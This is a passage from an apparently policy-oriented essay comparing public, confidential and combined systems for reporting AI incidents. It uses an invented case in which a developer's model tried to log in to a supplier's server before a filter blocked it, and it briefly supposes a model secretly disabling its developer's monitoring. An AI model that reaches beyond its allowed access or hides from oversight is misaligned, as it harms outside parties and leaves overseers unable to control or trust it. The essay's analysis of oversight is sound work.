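Under a public system, Northfield has to publish the event under its own name within 15 days. If the notice identifies the package, other developers can fix their settings the same day, and anyone can check later whether Northfield repeated the mistake. But the engineer's manager knows that the notice may produce a headline about an AI that tried to hack a medical company. Because the filter blocks many connections every day, it would be easy to class this one as routine.

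The reporting model used earlier gives a rough idea of the choice. With the same invented values, a benefit from reporting of 1, a loss of 20 if a hidden event comes out, and a loss of 8 from a public report, Northfield reports only if

1 + 20*q* > 8, or *q* > 0.35.

Nobody outside saw anything, so without an inspection the chance of discovery, *q*, is close to zero and the event stays hidden.

Under a confidential system, Northfield or the engineer sends a report to a neutral body that has no power to punish. An analyst calls to ask which version of the package was involved, then warns the other four developers and the people who maintain the package. The warning does not name Northfield, but each developer can rule itself out, and that leaves only four companies it could be. If the loss from reporting falls to 1, Northfield reports even when *q* is 0.01, because 1 + 0.2 is greater than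 1. The margin is only 0.2, so the added effort of a long form could be enough to stop Northfield from reporting.

The public learns almost nothing except that the yearly total has gone up by one. If another developer ignores the warning, the neutral body cannot make it act, and outsiders will not know it was warned. Controllers at Reagan National had their warnings ignored in this way for more than a decade.

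**A combined system** would start with the same confidential report and warning. Auditors would also search a sample of alerts and transcripts, including some from developers that had reported nothing. If Northfield reported the near miss promptly, it would be protected from fines for it, much as pilots are. If the auditors found the alert but no report, Northfield would lose that protection and the regulator would publish its name.

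If the audits raise *q* to 0.1, the left side of the condition becomes 3, which is more than the loss of 1 from a confidential report but less than the loss of 8 from a public one. With these numbers, public reporting would also work if audits found more than 35 percent of hidden near misses. Logs make that detection rate easier to achieve for AI developers than for laboratories, but Anthropic's experience suggests that such thorough searches are difficult even for a company looking through its own records.

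Under the combined system, if the filter had failed and the model had logged in to the supplier's server, Northfield would have had to tell the supplier and the regulator, and the incident would have become public under Northfield's name. The engineer could still have spoken to the neutral body in confidence about why the new version had gone in without a check.

The system would also need a rule for companies that do not look for incidents. If it punished only the concealment of known events, Northfield could avoid punishment by ignoring the filter's alerts. Auditors would therefore have to check whether a developer searched its logs properly, as well as what it did with the results.

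### Whether secrecy would protect companies from accountability

Many critics would object that confidential reporting lets some of the world's richest companies hide their failures. Pilots and laboratory technicians need protection from much more powerful employers and regulators, but it is less obvious why a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would need it. People outside these companies bear part of the risk, and they cannot learn from an anonymized total which developer to avoid or whether the fines are large enough.

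The events of 2026 support this objection, since news of OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic's search. Outsiders could also compare Anthropic's July explanation with its later correction, because both were public. In a confidential system, the recipient might have accepted the first explanation and stopped investigating.

On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to release the federal framework for reviewing advanced models, which it said "must be public and should be developed in a transparent manner". The letter is not about incident reporting, but its objection to secrecy applies there too, because a confidential arrangement between the government and a few companies is hard for anyone else to check.

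The usual reply is to divide events by their effects, making serious harm public with the company named and keeping near misses confidential. Companies then could not keep secret the events that people most need to judge them by, and the confidential system would mainly collect reports of events that the public would never have heard about anyway. American aviation works roughly this way. Under today's AI laws, however, California and New York exempt even reports of catastrophic harm from public records requests and require only anonymized summaries.

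People can disagree about what counts as "serious," and a company would often be the one to decide. A simpler test would be whether the event affected anyone outside the developer. The false tip in Philadelphia would then be public because it reached a police website, even though it did little damage. Northfield's blocked login attempt would be confidential. This test is easy to apply and gives outsiders a right to know when a model has acted on them. It would also publicize some very small events, such as a model's use of a link-shortening service, but regulators could list those briefly.

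Deception doesn't fit this division well. A model that secretly disables its developer's monitoring may affect nobody outside the company, yet it could be better evidence of future danger than a clumsy break-in that did damage. SB 53 makes some deception reportable even when it causes no harm. A regulator could publish what the model did soon after receiving the report and withhold only the company's name for a fixed period, although with so few developers, someone would probably identify the company.
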